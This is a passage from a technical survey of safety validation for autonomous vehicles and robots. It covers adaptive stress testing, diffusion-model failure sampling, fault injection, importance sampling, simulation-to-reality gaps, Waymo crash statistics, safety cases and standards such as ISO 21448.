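| 0 | Brakes at 43 m, stops 9.7 m from the wall | −9.8 |
| 3 m, 0 | Brakes at 39 m, stops 5.7 m from the wall | −8.6 |
| 3 m, 6 m, 0 | Brakes at 35 m, stops 1.7 m from the wall | −8.1 |
| 3 m, 6 m, 9 m | Hits the wall | 89.1 |
| 9 m, 9 m, 9 m | Hits the wall | 86.2 |

The reward increases as the car stops closer to the wall, so the miss distance guides the search even before any run has crashed. In the most likely crash, the error grows as the car approaches the wall. This crash is 18 times as likely as the one with three 9-metre errors. The bonus for crashing also has to be large. With no bonus, the best crash would score −10.9, less than any safe run in the table, and the search would learn to avoid crashes.

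Under random sampling, this car would crash about once in 25,000 runs. A tester could try all 64 combinations of three errors, but 50 readings would produce more than 10³⁰ combinations.

For longer runs, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each branch is a disturbance it has tried, and from each point it follows the branch with the highest value of

$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

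where Q is the average total reward after taking that branch, N is the number of visits to the point, n is the number of times the search has taken the branch, and c is a constant. The first term favours branches that have done well, and the second favours branches the search has rarely tried. On reaching a new point, the search completes the run with random disturbances and updates Q along the whole path. It also adds new branches gradually and remembers the best run so far.

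Reinforcement learning can replace the tree search. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing and trained one neural network to find failures from a continuous range of starting positions and speeds, so that testers would not need a separate search for each start. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes the same example, in which the search controls both the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors.

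### Near-collisions between aircraft

*Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the tree search to prototypes of ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their altitude. The critical failure was two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Because the prototype was a compiled program whose internal state was hidden, the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator and returned to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds.

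The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 runs per encounter. With three aircraft, it found failures in 25 of 100 encounters, using 1,000 runs per encounter. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The researchers started from encounters likely to end in a near-collision and then searched for the most unfavorable chance events, so these results are not failure rates in service. A failure may still exist in the encounters where the search found none.

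Several failures happened because the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond. A pilot told to climb therefore started climbing from below the other aircraft. The instruction was out of date by then, even though every measurement was exact. With three aircraft, the search found cases in which each one received conflicting messages from the other two and they all flew at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

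The study assumed noiseless sensors and disturbed only the pilots' manoeuvres, so it did not test degraded sensing. It is useful here for its method, which researchers still use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), for example, describes it as a way to test ships.

### Testing with and without the safety layer

A variant called differential adaptive stress testing looks for cases in which one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators in parallel with the same random seeds. Let F be the bonus R_E if a system fails and −d if it does not. The final reward for systems 1 and 2 is then

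$$F_1 - F_2,$$

and the search again adds the logarithms of the probabilities at each step. It therefore drives the first system towards failure and the second away from it.

The researchers compared ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS, over 2,700 starting encounters and kept the ten best paths from each.

| System that failed while the other did not | Failures in 27,000 paths | Starting encounters they came from |
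|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | 39 | 22 |

The number of starting encounters is the fairer comparison, because paths from the same start may be variations on one failure. Both counts favour ACAS X, but the individual cases are more informative than the totals. ACAS X alerts later to avoid unnecessary alarms, and in some encounters with fast climbs or descents, that left too little time. In one case, the aircraft passed safely when TCAS gave no instruction, but following ACAS X's instructions brought them together.

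A tester can apply the same method to one controller with and without its safety layer.

| With the layer | Without the layer | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Safe | The layer caused the failure |
| Safe | Fails | The layer prevented the failure |
| Fails | Fails | The layer did not help |

When the protected system is system 1, the search looks for the failures in the first row, which LeClair and colleagues call induced collisions. With the systems swapped, it looks for the failures that the layer prevents. An ordinary search on the protected system mixes failures from the first and third rows, and a search on the controller alone can't find those in the first row.

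The simulation has to include whatever an intervention could harm. If a range sensor reads too short and the layer brakes hard on an open road, the search will find a collision only if there is a lorry behind the car. The run also has to continue after the car stops. Both systems should receive the same sensor errors. Using the same random seed guarantees this only while both systems behave alike, so fixing the sequence of errors itself is safer.

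### Unavoidable and repetitive failures

Searches often return failures that no controller could have avoided, or the same failure many times. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) simulated two cars approaching a crossing with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures the search returned, a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped.

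The first of the two reward changes tried gives a higher reward to failures that differ from those already found, with difference measured by the distance between the paths the cars and pedestrians took.

| Kind of failure | Original reward | Reward for different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Car does not brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

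This found two new kinds of failure, although most of the results were still the unhelpful kind.

The second change is to count a collision only if the car behaved improperly for more than a set share of the run. Corso and colleagues judged the car's behavior by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules about safe distances and braking. In a test with one pedestrian, the search with the original reward mostly found collisions in which the car was not at fault. In most of the collisions found with the new reward, the car broke the rules in more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

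Under these rules, an action is improper only once a collision is imminent. Earlier mistakes, such as driving too fast towards fog, therefore don't count, even though a safety layer may need to prevent them.

Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, asked people to label simulated traffic situations as dangerous or safe, then trained a network on the labels to guide the search. In one of two motorway scenarios, the median share of improper steps in the failures rose from 21 to 32 per cent. Their reward ignores how probable the disturbances are, so it favours clearer failures but not necessarily likelier ones. The search controlled the surrounding cars, not the sensors.

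### Generating failures with diffusion models

More recent methods try to produce many different failures in proportion to how likely they are. They use diffusion models, which are neural networks that turn random numbers into realistic samples through many small steps, as image generators do.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that make a car collide at a junction. Each sample is a sequence of 23 errors in the measured position and speed of another car. The researchers first simulate ordinary random errors, keep roughly the 10% of samples in which the cars came closest, and train the model on those. They then use the model to generate errors meant to bring the cars closer still, and repeat the process. The method requires no crash data and no knowledge of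 how the driving software works.

To check the results, they also ran about 770 million random simulations over three weeks. The car under test always came from the south.

| Other car comes from | Failures with random errors | Failures with the diffusion model | Increase | Coverage of known failures (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21.3% | 147,000 times | 0.80 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 430 times | 0.43 |
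| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 170 times | 0.78 |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 6 times | 0.90 |

An oncoming car from the north was the most dangerous case, with a failure rate over 500 times that of a car from the south. The model helped most where failures were rarest. For the north, 90 hours of training produced a sixfold gain. The model's coverage was low for the west, where it missed many of the failures that random sampling had found.

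A method with a high failure rate can still find little variety. An older method, which fits a bell curve to the errors that cause failures, had a higher failure rate than the diffusion model for the north (1.3 per cent) but a coverage of only 0.48. Repetition is also a problem for diffusion models. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025), researchers trained one model on all four directions, but the frequent failures from the north soon dominated the training data, so they had to train a separate model for each direction.

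These tests used a simple driving program. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for driverless lorries, which includes safety overrides, in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. A car cut in front of the lorry while random errors distorted the car's measured position. At 50 metres, the error along the road had a standard deviation of 2 metres.

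| Method | Runs | Share ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing produced a far higher collision rate than the diffusion model, but its errors were far less probable. A sensor that met the specification might never produce them, whereas the diffusion model's errors were about as likely as ordinary random noise. In a series of trial settings for the reward, reducing the fixed penalty for a run without a collision from 10,000 to 500 lowered adaptive stress testing's collision rate from 96 to 45 per cent and made its errors much more probable. The collision rate from such a search therefore depends partly on the tester's settings.

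Adaptive stress testing also kept finding variations of the same failure. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, which extracts the main patterns from data, and sorted 300 collisions into three groups. Errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors. Replaying each group's typical error pattern caused collisions in every scenario they tried.

The diffusion model's 300 runs included nine collisions. The researchers classified four as unavoidable because at some point the lorry would have had to brake harder than it could. That label is questionable, since any collision becomes unavoidable shortly before it happens. On average, the required braking exceeded the lorry's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, whereas the time to collision fell below the warning threshold 2.24 seconds before. A better planner or an earlier intervention might have prevented some of these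 four too.

### Faults in driving systems

Fault injection shows which kinds of degradation do the most harm. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that had to cross a street through a gap between five other vehicles. They injected faults by altering the list of vehicles that the perception software passed to the controller. They tested 200 fault settings with about 50 runs each and used 8,695 runs without an injected fault as the baseline.

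| Injected fault | Odds of a collision, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| One vehicle missing | 5.2 times |
| Blind region 40 to 60 degrees wide | 4.9 times |
| Positions rotated by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 times |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times |
| Delay of 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.8 times |
| All distances wrong by the same random percentage | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

Overall, the injected faults tripled the odds of a collision, from a baseline rate of a little over 1 per cent. The two worst faults removed real vehicles from the controller's view. Plausibility checks on individual readings can't catch such faults, because a missing vehicle leaves no reading to check.

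These figures understate the effect of a fault when it is present. Each setting had a fault probability between 1 and 50 per cent, and in half the settings a single random draw per run determined whether the fault occurred at all. If the runs were spread evenly, only about 18 per cent of the runs in those settings contained the fault. The grid is also too coarse to map a failure surface, since 50 runs with a true collision rate of 5 per cent would show no collision about 8 per cent of the time. Each run had only one kind of fault, so the study can't show which combinations are worst.

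The danger of a fault also depends on what the car is doing. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which driving software ran on a small embedded computer connected to a simulator. The tests dropped a share of the camera frames and measured how many manoeuvres the software completed.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
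| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Losing a tenth of the frames hardly affects a car following another, but it keeps the car from completing almost half of its overtaking attempts. A tester who tried only car-following would greatly overestimate how much frame loss the car can tolerate. But an incomplete manoeuvre isn't necessarily a crash, so the table measures performance more than safety.

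Engineers prepared these tests by hand. *FaultGene* itself is a language model that writes such tests automatically, and Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that it cuts preparation time by a factor of 72. Its tests reproduced the general trends but overstated success in the worst case, with 62.3 per cent of overtaking attempts succeeding at 10 per cent loss. Testers could use it to find conditions that might cause failure and then check the worst ones by hand.

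Small adversarial faults can change how a car drives. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated two cars sharing lidar data, one of them an attacker. The attacker falsified its reported position by at most half a metre, which made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. In 4 of 10 cases, the other car braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds to a collision instead of 2.6. In the worst case, it was still driving at 22 kilometres per hour with a tenth of a second left.

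### Camera faults in robot policies

Tests of robots controlled by large neural networks show why testers need to record more than whether a task succeeds. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T, with one of two cameras faulty. The faulty camera sent either black images or the same frozen image. In the simulations below, π0.5 also received the arm's measured joint positions, and the camera was faulty from the start of each of 150 episodes.

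| Fault | Task completed | Another object displaced | Sustained force above 100 newtons | Joint speed limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Room camera black | 23% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Room camera frozen | 3% | 39% | 37% | 85% |
| Wrist camera black | 21% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 43% | 36% | 38% |

Every fault hurt task completion, but frozen images were far less safe than black ones because the robot kept acting on a scene that no longer existed. When the wrist camera froze, the robot's movements were almost normal for the first second, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the fault began, they typically bore no relation to the correct direction. A safety layer that stopped the robot once its images were about a second old could therefore prevent most of the harm, provided the frozen images did not carry new timestamps.

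The worst combination depends on which failure matters. When the fault began after the gripper had closed, black images from the wrist camera caused more drops than frozen images did. For GR00T, the drop rate was 6.7 per cent with joint measurements and 42.7 per cent without them. A frozen wrist camera did less harm at that stage than at the start. With joint measurements, π0.5 completed 69 per cent of its tasks when the fault began after the gripper had closed and none when it began at the start.

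On a real robot, with ten trials per fault, π0.5 succeeded nine times when the room camera's image was black, five times when it was frozen, and never when the wrist camera had either fault. Two of the nine successes involved contact with something other than the target. Suh and colleagues also tried training the models with blacked-out images and replacing the network's internal representation of the faulty image. Both remedies raised success rates in some conditions but increased unintended contact or disturbed nearby objects in others, which a tester who recorded only completed tasks would have missed.

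## From test results to claims about safety

A search that makes a simulated lorry crash proves that the lorry can crash, but it doesn't measure how often lorries will crash on the road. Test results can support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example for the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| A failure exists | One run that ends in failure | It hits the wall with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a bias of 6 metres |
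| The failure region has this shape | Runs on both sides of the failure surface, across the whole range of conditions | It hits the wall whenever 20t + b exceeds 10 |
| Failures occur at this rate in use | Runs drawn from real operating conditions, or the shape plus the probability of each condition | It hits the wall in one stop in 4,300 |

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* sorts search methods by aim: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, or estimating the probability of failure. Results gathered for one aim can mislead when used to support another. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that scenarios chosen to expose failures do not directly show how often failures happen in operation.

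### One surface, two failure rates

If p(x) is the probability density of the conditions x in operation, the failure rate is

$$P(\text{failure}) = \int_{g(x)<0} p(x)\,dx.$$

The failure surface determines which conditions the integral covers, and the place where the machine works determines p(x). For the braking car, 20t + b is the part of its 10-metre margin that delay and bias use up. Suppose this quantity is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 metres in both places and a mean of 3 metres in a dry inland town and 5 metres in a foggy harbour. The car then crashes in about one stop in 4,300 in the town and one in 160 in the harbour. The failure surface is the same in both places, so a tester who knew it perfectly but had no data from the harbour could not give a crash rate there.

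### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each run, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs with no failures, and more if any run fails.

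| Failures in n runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Runs needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

Small tests look weak by this standard. All 20 simulated trajectories in GUARDIAN's landmark test were safe, but 20 independent successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent. (GUARDIAN's case rests on its theorem, not on those 20 runs.)

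Even a long service record may not be enough to support a safety claim. The Airbus A330 and A340 had one accident like Qantas flight 72 in about 28 million flight hours. The true rate could still be as high as one in 6 million hours, about 170 times the level that matters in commercial aviation, which is one in a billion hours. To demonstrate that level through flight experience alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for over 340,000 years without an accident.

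*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) puts the accident rate of human drivers at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is in the range for fatal crashes. A driverless car would need to drive 200 million miles without such an accident to show that it is no worse than a human driver.

These figures apply only to setting an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate a rate of one in a million to within 20 per cent, a tester needs to observe about 96 failures, which takes about 96 million runs. The runs also have to be independent. Three million runs that replay 1,000 recorded road situations with fresh noise may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent runs if the outcome depends mostly on the situation.

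### Importance sampling

Testers can manage with far fewer runs if they draw dangerous conditions more often than these occur in use, then correct for it. Let p(x) be the real probability of condition x and q(x) the probability with which the tester draws it. The importance sampling estimate of the failure rate from n runs is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i)<0]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

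The indicator 1[…] is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that the tester draws 1,000 times as often as it really happens counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The car in the section on adaptive stress testing crashes once in 25,000 approaches. Each of its range readings is exact or too long by 3, 6 or 9 metres, and six of the 64 possible combinations of three readings lead to a crash. If a tester makes the four possibilities equally likely in each reading, 640 runs produce about 60 crashes, about ten from each of the six combinations.

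| Errors in the three readings | Real probability | Weight p/q | Weight of ten crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 9 m | 18 in a million | 0.00115 | 0.0115 |
| 6, 6, 9 m | 9 in a million | 0.00058 | 0.0058 |
| 3, 9, 9 m | 6 in a million | 0.00038 | 0.0038 |
| 6, 9, 9 m | 3 in a million | 0.00019 | 0.0019 |
| 9, 6, 9 m | 3 in a million | 0.00019 | 0.0019 |
| 9, 9, 9 m | 1 in a million | 0.00006 | 0.0006 |

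The weights add up to 0.0256. Dividing by 640 gives 0.00004, or one in 25,000, which is the correct rate. In a real test the counts would vary around ten, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 16 per cent. Plain random sampling would need about 920,000 runs to reach the same standard error.

Longer runs are harder, because the weight is a product over all the steps and a few runs can dominate the sum. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) write in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* that existing methods do not scale to systems with many states and long sequences of decisions. They propose a method that adapts its sampling to the current state.

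### When the sampling misses a failure region

Suppose a car hits a wall if its range sensor reads too long by at least 4 standard deviations. If the sensor reads too short by at least 3, the car brakes hard and a lorry hits it from behind. A tester who knows only about the wall centres the sampling on an error of +4. The car hits the wall in about half the runs, and after the tester correctly weights the results, the estimate settles at one crash in 32,000. But the true rate, including crashes with the lorry, is one in 720. The estimate misses the lorry because this sampling would produce an error of −3 or less only about once in 800 billion runs.

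The estimate is 44 times too low, and the tester could not tell this from the results. Arief and colleagues prove that when a region like the lorry's goes unsampled, the observed scatter can suggest a reasonably precise estimate even though the true error is very large.

One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from ordinary operation. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, calls this a defensive mixture in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. If 5,000 of the tester's 10,000 runs used ordinary sensor errors, about seven would end with the lorry. The runs would probably still miss a region with a probability of one in a million.

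Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier on a first batch of runs to draw a boundary that encloses the whole failure region, so that the final estimate errs on the high side. Their guarantee holds only if worse conditions never turn a failure into a success. The car with a timeout on old data does not meet this condition, because a longer delay can make it safe again.

Subset simulation needs no choice of q. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones, using margins c₁ > c₂ > … > c_m = 0:

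$$P(g<0) = P(g<c_1)\prod_{i=1}^{m-1} P(g<c_{i+1} \mid g<c_i).$$

The tester keeps the tenth of runs that came closest to failure, makes small changes to them to generate new runs, and repeats the process. Six stages can estimate a failure probability of one in a million with several thousand runs. But if the early near misses all involve the wall, the later stages may never find the failures involving the lorry, and the estimate is again too low, with no sign of the error in the results.

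### Failures in simulation and on real machines

All these methods estimate how often a simulated machine fails. If the simulated sensors fail differently from real ones, a more sophisticated estimator can't correct the resulting error.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compared tests in simulation with tests on a physical robot. A small wheeled robot, the LeoRover, followed a track by camera while the researchers altered some pixels in the camera images. They ran 60 alterations on the robot and ran each twice in simulation, for 120 comparisons.

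| | Robot left the track | Robot stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track in simulation | 58 | 3 |
| Stayed on the track in simulation | 28 | 31 |

When the robot failed in simulation, it nearly always failed on the real track too, but it also failed in 28 of the 59 comparisons where the simulation had succeeded. A simulated success was therefore very weak evidence that the real robot would succeed. Some of this gap arose because the real track had tighter turns than the simulated one. The alterations also came from a search for failures, so the result may not hold for ordinary camera noise.

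For *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella drove a one-sixteenth-scale car around a real track and a detailed virtual copy of the car around a simulated track. They tested three neural networks on camera images degraded by 19 effects, such as fog, blur and noise, each at five levels. For 58 per cent of the 285 cases, the outcome was equally severe in both settings; it was worse on the real car for 27 per cent and worse in simulation for 15 per cent. Of 86 cases that passed in simulation, 25 failed on the real car. The researchers trained separate networks for the two tracks, so the comparison includes differences in training. They also note that the simulator left out the delay between the network's decision and the real car's mechanical response.

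Both experiments suggest that simulation is much better at showing that a failure exists than at showing that a machine is safe. They used small vehicles on simple tracks, and the proportions could be very different for a full-sized car with a better simulator.

Adding a few physical tests to simulation can make failure predictions much more accurate. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) reports that predictions from simulation alone were 11 per cent accurate for a robot arm and 36 per cent for a model racing car. Adding a limited number of runs on the real machines raised accuracy to 89 and 100 per cent respectively. Stocco and colleagues chose which tests to repeat by taking the simulated successes in which the network had been least certain of its steering. Repeating 42 of the 86 cases on the real car would have exposed 21 of the 25 failures.

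Comparison with a real machine can also expose faults in the simulator. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared J-turns, in which a reversing car spins round to face its direction of travel, in simulation and on a real vehicle. Only the comparison showed that the simulator's errors in sideways acceleration and body roll were inconsistent with each other, since more sideways acceleration makes a real car roll more.

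Most research on the gap between simulation and reality doesn't establish whether it changes test results. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 measured more than one of four things: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They note that better-looking images may leave a car's driving unchanged, while a small timing error can reverse the result of a test near a braking threshold. For a safety layer that depends on fresh data, timing may deserve more attention than realistic scenery. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a neural network can also behave differently after developers convert it to run on a vehicle's smaller computer, where delay becomes important.

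### Wrong probabilities

Even a perfect simulator would give the wrong crash rate if the tester used the wrong p(x). Faults with a common cause, such as failures of a controller and a detector that share a camera, occur together far more often than their separate rates suggest. If fog causes both late data and range bias, a tester who treats the two as independent will underestimate the crash rate. Importance sampling does not correct this error, because its weights use the same wrong p(x).

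A test omits conditions that nobody listed, however likely they are on the road. One omitted condition may hardly matter, but there can be very many of them. If 1,000 kinds of surprise each occur once in 100 million miles, a car meets one every 100,000 miles on average, and fixing ten of them lowers that rate by only 1%. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* therefore objects to companies that dismiss an incident as an "edge case", and argues that each incident needs both an operational and an engineering response.

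p(x) is meaningless when an attacker chooses x after studying the safety layer. An attacker who knew about the 1.2-second hold in the Qantas computers and could inject false readings could reproduce the dangerous timing every time. A useful safety claim for this case describes the shape of the failure region instead of a failure rate, for example that no error below a stated size causes a crash.

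Stocco and colleagues also tested adversarial images and found that none did more harm on the real car than in simulation. They conclude that testers can rely on simulation for such attacks. That seems too strong for 36 cases with a single attack method, since a real attacker could try another method if the first failed.

A software update can change when a system fails, so three million clean runs of last month's version support a claim only about that version. Testers can repeat simulated runs after every release, but they can't repeat 200 million miles of driving. DNV (2026) considers one-time assurance insufficient for AI systems for this kind of reason. Some evidence remains valid after an update. For instance, new steering software doesn't change how far a radar's readings differ from the truth, so recordings of those errors are still useful. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods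 to work out which evidence is still valid, so that developers neither reuse all of it nor start again.

### What 271 million miles can show

Field data avoid the simulator's errors, and they include combinations of faults nobody thought of. The largest published record for driverless cars comes from Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82 per cent fewer, or a difference of 841 crashes. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had.

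Waymo chose the method and published the result itself, but an independent study supports it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than with human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same city streets.

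It is much weaker evidence about rare degraded conditions. Suppose badly degraded sensing affects one mile in 10,000, or about 27,000 miles of the total, and that human drivers crash at their usual rate in those miles.

| Waymo's injury-crash rate in the degraded miles | Expected crashes there | Overall reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The same as its average | 0.02 | 82% |
| 10 times the human rate | 1 | 82% |
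| 100 times the human rate | 10 | 81% |

Waymo's cars could be 100 times as dangerous as human drivers in those miles without noticeably changing the headline figure, for the same reason that 20 collisions hardly affected the completion rate of layer A. There is no evidence that the cars are that dangerous. The figure also puts a limit on how much total harm there has been so far, because it includes injury crashes in degraded conditions. That limit may not hold if the cars move to a place where such conditions are common.

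Waymo itself describes several limits of its comparison. The comparison covers only surface streets in cities without appreciable snow. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, combines many software releases, and still includes too few miles for a separate result on deaths. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' happened in the dark, although radar and lidar don't need daylight. This may only mean that robotaxis do more of their driving at night.

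Some harm does not appear in such data. A crash counts only if something touches the Waymo car, so a collision between two other cars swerving around a stalled robotaxi would be missing. During the San Francisco blackout, an ambulance reached a patient 40 minutes late, and any harm from that delay would also be missing.

Stress tests and field data can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If the conditions fall into separate groups,

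$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_j P(\text{condition } j)\; P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition } j).$$

A fleet's logs can measure the first factor before any crash occurs, and stress tests can estimate the second without waiting for fog. A public count of the miles a fleet drives with visibility below 60 metres would therefore be more useful for estimating this risk than data from another 100 million miles in good weather. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and ConsumerAffairs notes that other companies don't have to disclose theirs.

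### Safety cases

Waymo uses a safety case to assess whether its cars are safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's remaining risk is reasonable. Waymo says that its crash statistics do not settle whether the cars are safe enough. The company evaluates each software release before deployment and uses the crash data afterwards to check that the process works.

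A safety case for the braking car with an age limit might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops in time if its data are at most 0.2 seconds old and the bias is at most 6 metres | A proof, and tests of the brakes | A wet road |
| The layer knows how old its data are | Tests with injected delays and repeated frames | False timestamps |
| The bias exceeds 6 metres in fewer than one stop in a million | Range readings compared with surveyed distances | Weather missing from the recordings |
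| The car is safe where it halts | Traffic data and records of earlier stops | Fog on a busy road |

The statistical burden falls on the third claim, which still needs about three million independent stops with no excessive bias. But engineers can measure bias on every drive, with a human at the wheel, without risking a crash. The last column gives critics something specific to check. DNV similarly argues that a failure-rate claim that depends on assumptions is still valuable if people can examine and update those assumptions. A safety case can be wrong or self-serving, particularly if only the company that wrote it can read it.

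### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics, such as a broken sensor. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when low sun blinds a working camera. Developers following it identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, including sensor limitations, test the system's response, and look for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate, so developers have to define and justify their own acceptance criteria.

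Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared, according to Lambertenghi and colleagues. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also checks its virtual tests against physical ones, but its procedure allows the simulated car to have idealised perception. A good result in those virtual tests is therefore little evidence of how the car behaves when its cameras are degraded.

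Aviation rules are more specific. American certification rules for large aircraft set the one-in-a-billion level for catastrophic failures and also require that no single failure be catastrophic. For satellite navigation, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets limits on undetected errors as well as on accuracy. In cruise, the chance of an excessive position error without a timely warning must be at most one in ten million per hour. The warning must come within five minutes in cruise and within ten seconds on a basic instrument approach, when the aircraft is near the ground. A single requirement therefore covers both missed and late detections, whereas ISO 21448 leaves such a requirement to each carmaker. The aviation limits address faults and signal disturbances, so an aircraft that meets them may still accept a false position from a spoofer.
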